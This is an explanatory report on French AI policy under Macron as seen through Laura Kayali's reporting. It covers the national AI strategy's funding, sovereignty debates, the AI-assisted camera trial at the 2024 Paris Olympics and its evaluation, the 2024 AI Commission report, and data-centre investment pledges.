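# Laura Kayali's reporting on French AI policy and technological sovereignty under Macron

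## Who Laura Kayali is, and the French AI strategy in brief

Laura Kayali is a defence correspondent in the Paris office of POLITICO Europe. She previously covered technology policy for eight years. That period overlapped with a wider French effort to depend less on American technology and with the AI programme of Emmanuel Macron, who became president in 2017 and launched a national AI strategy in spring 2018. Her traceable reporting on AI in France is all about the surveillance software that France authorised for the 2024 Paris Olympics. Information on the strategy, its funding and the debate over sovereignty comes instead from auditors, ministers and parliament.

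### From technology to defence

*Politico hires Kayali to cover tech in Europe* (Roush, 2018) lists Kayali's degrees as a master's in public and institutional communication from CELSA and a degree in international economics from EMLYON Business School. She first worked for POLITICO in Brussels from September to December 2015, contributing to Morning Tech, a daily newsletter for paying subscribers. She then spent two and a half years in Brussels at Contexte, a French outlet that covers policymaking. POLITICO rehired her to cover technology across Europe, starting on 5 November 2018.

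Laura Kayali now covers France's defence policy, armed forces and weapons programmes, according to her Warsaw Security Forum speaker biography, *Laura Kayali*. She covered technology for eight years, five of them in Brussels. The biography lists platforms, privacy and competition as her main subjects in an open-ended list that does not include AI.

The biography doesn't date her switch to defence. Counting eight years from her first POLITICO job would put it in September 2023, while counting from her arrival at Contexte, in about the spring of 2016, would put it in the spring of 2024. There are two signs of defence work between those dates. Gasson (2024), writing for Finabel, a centre for cooperation between European armies, cites an article by Wax and Kayali on the €100 billion defence fund that Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, proposed on 9 January 2024. In late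 February, Kayali asked the European Commission for documents about an existing EU defence fund. Breton was responsible for both technology and the defence industry, so a technology reporter could well have co-written the January article, but the February request is harder to explain that way. She most likely switched around the end of 2023 or the start of 2024, though this is an inference.

Kayali had probably changed beat by 13 March 2024, when the AI Commission, the group of experts that advised Macron on AI, delivered its report. No article under her name on that report, or on the later data-centre deals, has been found. Her change of beat may fully explain this. The lack of articles is also only weak evidence that she didn't cover these subjects, since POLITICO publishes part of its technology coverage in newsletters for subscribers.

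Some of her working method is visible in her public requests for EU documents. EU Regulation 1049/2001 gives people a right of access to documents of the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, and the website AsktheEU publishes requests sent through it, with the replies. Her profile there, *Laura Kayali*, lists about 40 requests since 2019. That year she asked at least six Commission departments about meetings with Amazon, and three about Microsoft. In 2020 she asked about TikTok. In spring 2023 she asked about meetings that the cabinet of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had held with Amazon, Microsoft and Netflix. Of the 25 requests with the latest activity, the site marks three as successful and fifteen as partly successful. None of the 25 has AI in its title, and most concern lobbying, particularly which companies got meetings and what officials wrote down about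 them.

Kayali (2023) made one such request in a letter of March 2023, *Breton/Breton cabinet meetings with Thalès, Dassault and TikTok*. TikTok's head of public policy in Europe had said publicly that the company's general counsel met a member of Breton's cabinet on 7 March. Kayali pointed out that the cabinet's transparency register did not mention the meeting, and asked for the documents. She also requested documents from two meetings with French companies, one between Breton and the defence and electronics group Thales, and the other between one of his staff and the software maker Dassault Systèmes. She was already looking at a defence contractor while still covering technology.

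Kayali's February 2024 request concerned the European Defence Fund, which has about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. Outside experts help the Commission choose which projects to fund, and the Commission does not have to publish their names. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had opened an inquiry into how the Commission excludes experts with conflicts of interest. Kayali (2024), in *European Defence Fund and conflicts of interest*, asked for the correspondence between the two bodies and the internal notes behind it. The Commission closed her first attempt because she had left out a postal address, extended its deadline on the second, and then released two documents. She appealed on 29 April, objecting that both had been "publicly accessible for months", and asked instead for a specific draft letter that was nearly 18 months old. The Commission issued its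 final decision on 30 August, six months after she had filed.

### The national AI strategy and its money

Macron announced the national AI strategy in March 2018, after the mathematician Cédric Villani delivered a report on what such a policy should do. It had four strands: research and higher education, open data, support for the industries that AI would hit hardest, and ethics. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, is the fullest account of the results. The first phase, from 2018 to 2022, focused mainly on research. The state selected four university-led institutes, which host a total of 150 research chairs, and opened a public supercomputer called Jean Zay in 2019. It started at 16 petaflop/s (16 million billion calculations a second), when the American supercomputer Summit ran at 200. Extensions had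 brought it to 37 by June 2022, but after each one researchers still asked for more computing time than it could supply.

The state planned to spend €1,527 million on this phase but committed only €1,272 million. Funding for research rose from a planned €445 million to €588 million, and funding for public administration and data rose from €154 million to €204 million. Defence and security funding fell from €410 million to €366 million, and support for the wider economy fell from €390 million to €114 million. None of the €128 million meant for degree courses below the doctorate was spent. In 2025, about a third of Villani's recommendations had still largely not been acted on.

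A second phase, announced by the government in November 2021, was meant to move AI from the laboratory into companies. It was to total €2.1 billion, of which the state would pay €1.5 billion through France 2030, a €54 billion investment plan. Budgets then tightened, and ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. The Cour des comptes writes that France's technological dependence in generative AI looked almost complete. Officials made generative AI a fourth priority and trimmed other programmes to make room. The state's share fell to €1,055 million, a third less than announced. Of that, €688 million went to research and higher education, €221 million to AI for devices and to frugal and trustworthy AI, €136 million to generative AI, and €10 million, about 1 per cent, to helping companies adopt AI.

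That last figure conflicts with the government's own account. *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), a government brochure, credits the second phase with having made the spread of AI through the economy possible. The auditors found that the expected acceleration had not taken place. They were more positive about research and start-ups, noting that more than 1,000 French AI start-ups were active in 2025, twice as many as in 2021, and that they had raised nearly €2 billion in 2024. Macron announced a third phase at the Paris AI summit of February 2025, with adoption by companies again among its aims.

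| State money, in € million | First phase (2018–2022) | Second phase (2023–2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned or announced at the start | 1,527 | 1,500 |
| Budget after revision | – | 1,055 |
| Committed | 1,272 | 830 (by 30 June 2025) |
| Paid out | – | 289 (by 30 June 2025) |

Published totals for the cost of the strategy differ. For the first phase, some accounts give about €1.5 billion and others about €1.85 billion. The lower figure matches the state's initial plan, before commitments fell some €250 million short. The higher one probably comes from a wider count. Ministries funded the first phase largely from existing budgets and general innovation funds that also paid for much else, so someone had to decide how much of that money to label as AI. According to the Cour des comptes, this difficulty accounts for the largest gaps between its own count and the government's published figures.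 The auditors add that nobody kept a rigorous running tally, that officials struggled to reconstruct one afterwards, and that the sums announced for private co-funding were not based on a sound method.

Two later figures are also easy to misread. "€1.5 billion" is also the state's announced share of the second phase, so the same number can refer to two different programmes. And by the end of 2024, France 2030 as a whole had committed an estimated €3.4 billion to AI, but that sum includes projects well outside the strategy. The safest measure of the state's backing for its own programme is the amount it had committed by mid-2025, roughly €2.1 billion over the two phases.

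### Three meanings of sovereignty

Macron uses the term "strategic autonomy" to mean that France and Europe should be able to act without depending on other powers in defence, industry and technology. The idea comes from defence and long predates French AI policy. IRIS (2024), a Paris research institute on international affairs, calls it the keystone of French defence policy and traces the industrial strategy behind it to the 1950s. Other European countries also want some autonomy, but after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, many of them turned first to the United States for the weapons they lacked. According to IRIS, France and its neighbours can disagree about what European autonomy should mean, above all in relations with countries outside the EU, because they give the goal different weight.

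AI sovereignty is narrower. It means a country's ability to build, run and keep using AI without a foreign state or company being able to stop it. In political speech, the word can refer at different times to who owns the company, where the hardware is located, or who can cut off access by law or by technical means. These questions can have different answers.

A data centre near Paris owned by an American company is French by location, since it draws French electricity and can keep data in the country, but American by ownership. Who controls it depends on less visible details, such as who administers the accounts, whose software runs on the machines, and whether Washington can give the operator binding orders. French ownership would not guarantee French control, because a French company that trains its models on imported chips can still lose its supply.

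The third question could seem theoretical until June 2026. On 12 June the US government told Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company then switched both models off for all customers, to be sure of complying. The order applied according to the user's nationality, so moving the servers to France would not have helped a French customer. The Next Web (2026) reports that the EU then negotiated with the White House, because the company could not restore the service. Washington lifted the restriction on 30 June, after eighteen days, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

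Politicians in Paris discussed AI in terms of defence. The Assemblée nationale's *Accès à Fable 5* records an exchange in which Paul Midy, a member of parliament from Macron's camp, asked what the French would say if their nuclear deterrent depended on a decision by Donald Trump, and recalled de Gaulle's decision in 1958 to build a French bomb. Roland Lescure, the economy minister, found the comparison apt. He called for a sovereign French and European AI, and pointed to an additional €650 million for France 2030, which the prime minister had announced that morning.

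The comparison with the bomb makes the AI programme sound more independent than it is, though. De Gaulle wanted a weapon that France could build and control by itself, while the AI strategy has relied on foreign partners from early on. The Cour des comptes, which audited the strategy, counts some of that reliance as success, noting that France leads Europe in the number of foreign AI investment projects and hosts more research and decision centres of the world's leading AI companies than any other European country. The American company Meta and the Chinese company Huawei are among the private backers of the university clusters that received the largest share of second-phase money. None of this is improper, and it may well improve the research, but it serves a different goal from the one Midy described.

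The auditors' recommendations touch on all three meanings without separating them. They want the state to watch takeovers of AI companies more closely, which is about ownership. They also want it to invest in "sovereign" data storage, which mixes location and control. On chips they ask only for a "realistic ambition", which implies that France can go only so far alone. A committee of inquiry of the Assemblée nationale later questioned magistrates from the audit office about digital dependence. The hearing opened with praise for France as a driving force in Europe's effort to free itself from foreign technology, followed by the office's finding that the country was struggling to achieve the digital sovereignty it sought.

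## The AI surveillance cameras of the Paris Olympics

In March 2023 Kayali reported for POLITICO that French lawmakers had approved AI-assisted cameras for the 2024 Paris Olympics. The software, known as algorithmic video surveillance, scans camera footage for predefined events, such as a crowd surge or an abandoned bag, and alerts an operator. Parliament did not adopt the final text until 12 April, according to the think tank Renaissance Numérique (2023), and the law dates from 19 May. Article 10 allowed the software as an experiment until 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games.

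In July 2023 Kayali followed this with a history of French surveillance from Napoleon to the Games. She attributed France's move towards mass surveillance partly to a strong, centralised state, a powerful law-enforcement community, politics increasingly focused on law and order, and the terrorist attacks of the 2010s. She added that Macron's pursuit of strategic autonomy helped French security companies compete with American, Israeli and Chinese rivals.

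The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation required by the 2023 law, supports the commercial point. Members of parliament and independent experts sat on the committee alongside the police and transport companies that had used the software. The committee traces the project to a 2020 agreement between the state and the security industry. Between late 2020 and summer 2021, officials discussed with the head of the CNIL, France's data protection authority, how to have French technologies ready for the Games. They wanted a legal framework for a French AI that would be effective and ethical, give the police useful tools and motivate French industry. French police already used foreign products. In December 2024 the CNIL gave the interior ministry and six towns formal notice over their use of BriefCam, an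 Israeli-founded program for searching recorded footage.

### The security case and the limits in the law

Several cities, including Nice and Marseille, had bought AI camera systems before 2023. In July 2022 the CNIL said the police could use such software in real time only if a specific law allowed it, so the government needed one. It argued first that there were too few people to watch the existing cameras. The national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them. Planners expected more than 13 million spectators at some fifty sites and estimated they would need 22,000 private guards a day. After the security failures at the Champions League final near Paris in May 2022, the government's delegate for major sports events and two Senate committees recommended using algorithms to watch crowds.

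A national risk analysis ranked lone attackers with guns, suspicious objects, break-ins and dangerous crowding among the most critical risks. It shaped the list of eight events that an August 2023 decree allowed the software to flag: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, people or vehicles in a closed or sensitive area, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd surges, excessive crowd density, and fires.

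The law banned facial recognition, any other biometric identification and any link to other personal data files. It confined the software to sports, leisure and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, and to the transport serving them. The prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use, for a month at most. An alert could not by itself justify a decision about anyone. In the tender, the state went further and ruled out software that keeps learning once installed. It also dropped the option of analysing drone footage because the products were not ready.

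### From camera to patrol

The supplier first trains the software on short video clips labelled with what happens in them, such as a person falling. According to La Quadrature du Net (2025), the digital rights group that has led the opposition, the software appeals to the police because it lets a smaller team pick out events from many video feeds.

Technicians then calibrated the software while an interior ministry official watched. They drew a detection zone on each camera's picture and set a threshold for alerts. A typical threshold for crowd density was more than ten people, at over five per square metre. A suitcase might trigger an alert after a minute unattended. During the event, servers analysed the live footage and sent the operator alerts giving the camera, the time and the type of incident. The software did not mark the part of the picture that had triggered the alert. The operator,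 a specially authorised police officer or transport security agent, had to find the cause, check other cameras if necessary and decide whether to send anyone.

The purchasing fits Kayali's description of a centralised state. Cities and transport companies had to take the software from the interior ministry rather than choose their own supplier. The national testing laboratory tried five products on footage prepared by the ministry. Wintics came first for the Paris region and for public transport, Videtics for the south-east and overseas territories, and ChapsVision for the rest of the country. All three companies are French. Nobody used ChapsVision's software and only the town of Cannes used Videtics's, so the trial was mostly a test of Wintics. From April to December 2024, the trial covered 33 events, using about 800 cameras at about 70 places.

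### What the software caught

Accuracy depended heavily on the type of event. The table gives the share of alerts that were false and the committee's overall judgement. RATP runs the Paris metro.

| Event | User and period | Alerts | False alerts | Committee's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into a closed area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 21% | Satisfactory |
| Entry into a closed area | SNCF, six events | 893 | 26% | Satisfactory |
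| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 12% | Satisfactory |
| Crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 10% | Satisfactory |
| Wrong-way movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0% | Satisfactory |
| Crowd surge | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0% | Uncertain |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 78% | Uneven |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, six events | 629 | 67% | Uneven |
| Weapon | Cannes | No count | No count | Uneven |
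| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 43% | Very poor |
| Person on the ground | Paris police, Cannes | No count | No count | Very poor |

Some of the software's mistakes were comic. It mistook headlights and shop signs for fires and, in Cannes, a pavement for a person on the ground. The weapons detector reacted to people scratching their noses but missed some police officers' guns. The software also confused bags with benches, bins and puddles. This was a more serious disappointment because the railways badly wanted help with abandoned objects, which force SNCF to set up a security cordon about 14,000 times a year.

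Even the good figures show only how often an alert was wrong, not how many incidents the software missed. To measure that, someone has to watch all the footage and compare it with the alerts, which the users rarely did. The Paris police collected no statistics during the Olympics. The number of alerts also depended on the software's settings. RATP set the speed threshold for a crowd surge so high that it received no alerts of that kind during the Games.

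Even correct alerts were seldom useful. Of SNCF's 270 abandoned-object alerts during the Olympics, 102 were correct, but 81 of those were for cleaning equipment. RATP had 1,569 correct alerts of all kinds during the Olympics and passed 14 to its security control room. At the Cannes film festival, the software raised 37,194 alarms, and none of those that staff managed to process required an on-site check. During a later Cannes trial with better settings, officers did respond to an alert at a Christmas funfair, where they found a blunt katana that someone had won as a prize.

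The Comité d'évaluation counted very few interventions that would not have happened without the software. The Paris police made one, SNCF seven and RATP a handful. The Paris police reported that 55 alerts during the Paralympics led their command room to act, but "act" covers many responses other than sending a patrol. The committee called the software's operational value "limited but real". This is partly because the Olympics, with so many police present, were an odd place to test a substitute for police attention. The software helped most where there were too few officers to see everything but enough to respond. The one police success came at Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing venue, where cameras watched a large closed area without permanent patrols.

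### The objections

La Quadrature du Net told members of the Comité d'évaluation in June 2024 that the Games were a pretext for bringing intrusive technology into French law, and that its permanent use was already likely. Renaissance Numérique had called the trial a pseudo-experiment from the start. Good evidence supports this suspicion. In September 2024, four months before the evaluation came out, Laurent Nuñez, the Paris police prefect and later interior minister, told members of parliament that he strongly favoured renewing the trial and would push for it. RATP staff wanted the software to detect fights and track individuals without biometrics, and SNCF's operators thought automatic real-time searches for people would be useful. These were only wishes, and the committee found no use of the software beyond what the law allowed, but they show that there was pressure to expand its use.

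It is harder to settle whether the system already handled biometric data. As evidence that it did, La Quadrature du Net pointed to its use of people's silhouettes, and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, to its use of the way they walk. The committee answered that the law defines biometric data as data that can identify a unique person, and that the software neither identified anyone nor kept anything about an alert beyond the date, time, camera and type of event. It accepted the system as lawful "at this stage" while noting the dispute. The committee described the software fairly, but an operator in the control room could still follow a flagged person by eye from one camera to the next.

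The national human rights commission (CNCDH) warned in its *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024) that people tend to follow a computer's alerts, so that the operator ends up carrying out the machine's instructions. The RATP figures suggest that operators were quite willing to disregard alerts, at least when they had plenty of colleagues on the ground, but they don't show whether operators stopped looking at screens that the software had not flagged. The committee found no case of discrimination, but it did find that the software sometimes mistook seated people, including homeless people, for abandoned objects.

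Another criticism is that the law served industry. La Quadrature du Net writes in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that companies have worked closely with politicians for years to legalise the software. The planning history shows that helping French industry was an explicit aim. The contracts were small, about €886,000 in all by January 2025, but a legal market with the Olympics as a reference was surely worth more to the winners. The law also hurt some companies, because it allowed narrower uses than many suppliers wanted. SNCF and RATP cancelled their 2024 tests under Prevent, an EU-funded programme for tracing the owners of abandoned luggage, because of these limits. In June 2024 a judge at the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, refused to suspend a CNIL finding against Veesion, whose software looks for suspicious gestures in shops.

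The critics had little public support. In the committee's survey of 1,005 people in December 2024, 81 per cent favoured AI cameras that cannot identify anyone, and 76 per cent favoured ones that can. Many of the same people were uneasy, as 62 per cent of respondents expected such cameras to make general surveillance commonplace.

### From a trial to 2030

The experiment lapsed on 31 March 2025. Parliament had voted to extend it in a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council ruled on 24 April that the extension had not even an indirect link to the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a later submission to the Council.

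A law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Olympics revived the trial until 31 December 2027, according to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. In committee, the Assemblée's minutes show, one speaker argued that the 2023 law had come too close to the 2024 Games, which had hampered the camera trial in particular, and that parliament should act earlier this time. The speaker wanted the trial to continue but accepted an end date before the 2030 Games because an experiment should not drag on. An opponent quoted in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025) objected that companies wrote the algorithms without any real public control. This objection is overstated, since there were laboratory tests and the ministry supervised calibration, but the state had learned little about any supplier except Wintics.

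Four months after reviving the trial, parliament extended it again through the Ripost law, a public-order law that also covers illegal raves and street stunts. Parliament adopted the law on 21 July 2026, as RTL's *Rodéos, protoxyde d'azote, amende pour consommation de stupéfiants* (2026) reports, and the Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August. A government amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, had restored the extension to the bill, with an end date of 31 December 2030. Green deputies led by Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues tried to keep the 2027 date, arguing that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software worked.

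Article 50 of the new law changes the date and, according to La Quadrature du Net, also lets police use the software around buildings and places open to the public that face a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm, even when no event is taking place. Permits can last three months and can be renewed for as long as the threat persists. As of September 2026, the ministerial order listing the buildings had not yet appeared.

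The evaluation offers some support for longer deployments, since users got better results once they had time to adjust the cameras. But the committee wrote that the trial could not show whether AI video surveillance is worthwhile in general. The Ripost law also loosens the restriction to particular events and the time limits on permits, both of which the Constitutional Council had counted in 2023 among its reasons for finding the earlier law compatible with privacy.

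The law authorising AI surveillance cameras still does not cover shops. Paul Midy, a deputy, proposed an amendment to legalise software that analyses customers' movements in supermarkets, but a joint committee of the two chambers removed it. According to La Quadrature du Net, shops are installing such software on a large scale anyway.

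## The 2024 AI commission report and the data-centre deals

The French state spent less than €1 million on software for the Olympic cameras. In March 2024, a few weeks before the camera trial began, the AI Commission asked the state to spend about €27 billion on AI over five years. The state has committed only a small fraction of that. Private investors, many of them foreign, have promised several times as much for data centres in France, but they had built little by late 2026.

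### What the commission proposed

Élisabeth Borne's government set up the commission on 19 September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT came out. Its co-chairs were Philippe Aghion, an economist who studies innovation, and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure. The other members included Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral AI, France's best-known developer of AI models. All the members sat in a personal capacity, but Mensch's company stood to gain from much of what they recommended.

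The French Artificial Intelligence Commission argued in *AI* (2024) that France had largely missed the digital boom and must not miss the next one. It estimated by historical analogy that AI could raise French GDP by €250 billion to €420 billion by 2034. Electricity added about 1.3 percentage points a year to European productivity growth in the 1920s, and digital technology added about 0.8 points in the United States around 2000, so the commission applied both rates to France. This assumes that France will adopt AI as well as the United States adopted computers, although by the commission's own account France adopted computers less successfully.

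On sovereignty, the commission took a middle position it called interdependence. It argued that France could not be self-sufficient but could gain bargaining power by becoming strong in a few parts of the AI supply chain, which would require money, compute, data and skilled people.

The commission put funding first because France was so far behind the United States. In 2022, venture capitalists invested $2.8 billion in AI in France and $56.8 billion in the United States. Relative to the size of its economy, France was investing between a quarter and a third as much. The commission wanted to steer household savings towards innovation, for instance by changing the tax rules on life insurance. As a quicker measure, it proposed a €10 billion "France & AI" fund, with €3 billion from the state and €7 billion from large companies.

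The AI Commission based its target for computing power on the number of likely users. It wanted France to have enough by 2026 for five companies training large models, 50 adapting existing models and 1,000 simply using them. It counted in H100s, chips from the American company Nvidia that developers then used for the most demanding work. Its assumptions imply 2,000 chips for each company in the first group, 200 in the second and 10 in the third, or 30,000 in total, which would draw 21 megawatts (MW). Meta alone planned to buy 300,000 such chips in 2024.

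The commission recommended joint purchasing of computing time, a public guarantee that new data centres would find users, and help with grid connections. Companies renting compute for research would get a tax credit if they used a centre in France. The commission wanted European suppliers to emerge, but foreign suppliers could also bid because its conditions covered where the machines were located, not who owned them.

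The data proposals would cost little but were more sensitive. Researchers who want French health data may need up to three prior authorisations, which EU law does not require. The commission wanted to abolish these, leave researchers responsible for complying with the law, and add innovation to the mandate of the CNIL, the data protection authority. The commission also proposed a platform where AI developers could negotiate with the holders of digitised French books, films and archives. When the co-chairs presented the report to members of parliament on 26 March 2024, senator Sonia de La Provôté complained that it seemed to treat the protection of patients as an obstacle, according to the Assemblée nationale's minutes, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024).

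The most ambitious recommendation was a World AI Organization, which France would launch at the AI summit it was due to host. States and intergovernmental bodies would hold half the seats, and researchers, companies, non-profits and local authorities the other half. The organisation would set binding standards and, like the UN's climate panel, review the science. A separate fund would spend about €500 million a year on AI in the public interest, and big investors in computing power would reserve 1 per cent of that power for developing countries. The summit took place in Paris in February 2025 without founding any such organisation.

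### What €5 billion a year would buy

The commission estimated the cost of each of its 25 recommendations. The total is €27.4 billion over five years, so the "€5 billion a year" it advertised is rounded down.

| Purpose | € million over five years |
|---|---|
| A European industry for AI chips | 7,700 |
| Digital infrastructure and AI in public services | 5,500 |
| AI companies and business modernisation, including the fund | 3,600 |
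| Health data and care | 3,000 |
| Adoption of AI by companies | 2,600 |
| Courses in universities and schools | 1,200 |
| Researchers and other talent | 1,035 |
| Compute | 1,000 |
| AI tools for schools | 1,000 |
| Everything else | 766 |

The AI Commission describes all of the €5 billion as annual public investment, equal to 0.3 per cent of public spending. The €7 billion from companies would almost certainly be additional, since the line containing the €10 billion fund costs the state only €3.6 billion.

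Compute gets less than 4 per cent of the total, because the commission expected private operators to pay for most of the data centres. Chips get the most, which is the weakest part of the plan. At the hearing, the deputy Alexandre Sabatou pointed out that Europe makes only 6 per cent of the world's semiconductors and that Nvidia had spent €7.4 billion on research and development in 2023. The commission was thus offering a new industry about as much over five years as Nvidia spent on research and development in one. Aghion had argued earlier in the session that Europe should aim for the next generations of chips, which only makes sense if they give newcomers a chance to compete. Neither co-chair responded to Sabatou's figures.

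Aghion also told the Assemblée nationale that the state had put about €3 billion into AI over eight years. The plan would therefore have increased annual spending about thirteenfold. He thought this affordable because public spending was already due to rise by more than €200 billion over five years, so the government only had to choose which parts should grow fastest. Other members were more worried about the public finances, and one asked about cuts the government had just announced to research and universities.

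### AI risk and the counter-report

In the report's chapter on whether people should be afraid of AI, the AI Commission begins its answer with "No". It sorts the risks into three groups: errors and bias, malicious use, and effects on society as a whole, such as the concentration of power in a few companies. It compares fear of AI to the old fear that fast trains would blind their passengers. It writes that today's systems will not end humanity, and that the danger from later ones is "still hypothetical" and should not dominate policy. In a later chapter, the Commission accepts that machines will overtake people in more and more areas, but expects this to happen gradually.

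A counter-report, *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"), changed "our ambition" in the commission's French title to "our fears". It objected that the commission had dismissed experts' warnings without justification.

The objection is largely fair on the risk of extinction. The commission says the models of 2024 were not to be feared because none of them could outdo people at everything. But the experts were mostly worried about later models, and for those the commission only says it expects slow progress, without arguing for it. It also miscites the experts' warning, describing the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but footnoting an earlier open letter that called for a pause in AI development. The objection is weaker on biological weapons, where the commission cites an experiment by the RAND Corporation, an American research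 institute, to support its view that generative AI helped no more than an online search.

The commission wrote that France must be able to evaluate the most advanced AI systems, but its plan gave evaluation €15 million over five years, about 0.05 per cent of the total. That budget is probably a better guide than its statements to how seriously it took the issue. The commission also advised against having a single French "AI Safety Office" enforce the EU's AI Act, preferring regulators who know each sector.

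The co-chairs do not seem to have answered the counter-report, which came out after their hearing. Nobody raised extinction at the hearing. Senator Sylvie Vermeillet asked about deepfakes and fraud, and Bouverot replied that watermarks, prosecution and public education would help. She called the commission's attitude "reasoned optimism", according to the Assemblée nationale.

The public was warier. The commission cites a 2023 survey in which 68 per cent of French respondents wanted a pause in AI development. In a 2026 poll for CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, 42 per cent wanted a strong slowdown or a temporary pause, and only 8 per cent wanted to go faster (*Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA*). The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between 68 and 42 per cent doesn't show that opposition fell.

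### The investors arrive

At the Paris summit Macron announced €109 billion in investment commitments meant to help Europe compete with Stargate, the American data-centre programme backed by OpenAI and the Japanese group SoftBank. Bloomberg's *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026) reports that his advisers call the effort "Project Marengo", after a battle Napoleon won in 1800.

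The best-known commitment came from MGX, an Emirati investment fund, after Macron negotiated personally with the president of the United Arab Emirates. MGX committed to a one-gigawatt site, nearly 50 times the commission's target of 21 megawatts. By June 2026, the planned capacity had grown to three gigawatts, according to Bloomberg.

The site is at Fouju, a village of 650 people between Paris and Fontainebleau. Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report from June 2026, puts the cost at €50 billion and lists MGX, the French state investment bank, Mistral and Nvidia as funders. The regional environment authority called the scale "extraordinary". Planners were still holding meetings to explain the project to residents sixteen months after the summit.

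SoftBank made a bigger promise in June 2026 at Choose France, Macron's investment summit. Its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, said it would build and operate 5 GW of capacity, an investment that could reach €75 billion, according to Tech Times' *SoftBank Bets Up to €75 Billion on Nuclear-Powered AI Data Centers* (2026). The first phase, at Bosquel, Bouchain and Loon-Plage (near Dunkirk) in northern France, should provide 3.1 GW by 2031, according to the Serbian news item *SoftBank investira 75 milijardi evra u izgradnju francuskih data centara* (2026). In November a 1.3 GW SoftBank project obtained fast-track status, according to a one-line Chinese report, 东方财富网's *软银在法国获得1.3吉瓦数据中心项目的快速通道地位* (2026). Fast-track status should speed up the paperwork, but it is not a construction contract.

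Even the total for that summit is uncertain. Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, reports more than €110 billion for AI and data centres alone, with about 10 GW of capacity. Stanciuc (2026), in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*, gives only €93 billion for all of Choose France, so either the two journalists counted different things or one of them is wrong. SoftBank's maximum investment makes up most of either figure.

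The state's own contribution that month was much smaller. Prime minister Sébastien Lecornu announced an extra €655 million, which his economy minister rounded to €650 million in parliament. The Next Web's *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* lists the main uses: an AI assistant for about a million state employees, another for the public health insurer, a platform for public data, and support for compute, research and business. The government gave no breakdown of the sum, which would cover less than two months of spending at the rate the commission wanted.

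### Sought, committed, pledged and built

| Sum | Amount | Who pays | What the figure records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sought by the AI Commission | €27 billion over five years | The state | A proposal |
| Committed under the national AI strategy | About €2.1 billion, 2018 to mid-2025 | The state | Binding commitments |
| Added in June 2026 | €655 million | The state | An announcement |
| Pledged in February 2025 | €109 billion | Mostly private investors | Intentions |
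| Pledged by SoftBank in June 2026 | Up to €75 billion | SoftBank and its lenders | A ceiling |
| Contracted or built by late 2026 | No reliable total | Mostly private investors | The firmest large project traced here is worth €5 billion |

The €2.1 billion figure comes from the Cour des comptes. Most of that sum predates the commission's report, so it does not measure the government's response to the report.

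The last row matters most and has the least evidence. Data4, a data-centre operator that the Canadian investor Brookfield bought in 2023, has confirmed the launch of a €5 billion, 700 MW campus at Escaudain in the north. Telecompaper's *Data4 confirms EUR 5 bln data centre project in Hauts-de-France* says the four buildings will go up "over the coming years". Microsoft unveiled a €2 billion data centre in Alsace in mid-2024. Two years later, the project had got through the public inquiry and was waiting for the prefect's decision, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft makes progress with EUR 2 bln data centre project in Alsace*.

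Other projects have not gone ahead. Fluidstack, a cloud-computing start-up, pledged €10 billion in 2025 for a supercomputing site and then abandoned it, Bloomberg reports. The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries never made a French investment that had been promised large public subsidies. It is also uncertain whether SoftBank can finance its many AI commitments.

Adding these sums together would produce a meaningless total. Money in the commission's plan might go towards training teachers or modernising hospital records, while SoftBank's would buy buildings and equipment that it keeps. The sums also cover different years, and several overlap. The state investment bank is one of the funders at Fouju, so the "private" total may include some public money. The same pledge can also be reported in a summit total, in a company announcement and again when the project gets its permit.

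Comparisons between data centres can also be misleading. SoftBank's plan works out at €15 billion per gigawatt and Data4's at about €7 billion. The most likely explanation is that SoftBank includes the chips, which can cost more than the buildings, while Data4 leaves them to its customers. If so, some of the announced investment would go directly to Nvidia or another foreign chip supplier.

### Why nuclear power attracts them, and what holds them up

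Data centres run day and night, so they need steady power. French nuclear reactors supply it with very low carbon emissions, which helps technology companies keep their climate promises, and France usually generates more electricity than it uses. London has more AI jobs and research than Paris, but energy is more expensive in Britain. OpenAI paused a British data-centre project in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation, according to Bloomberg.

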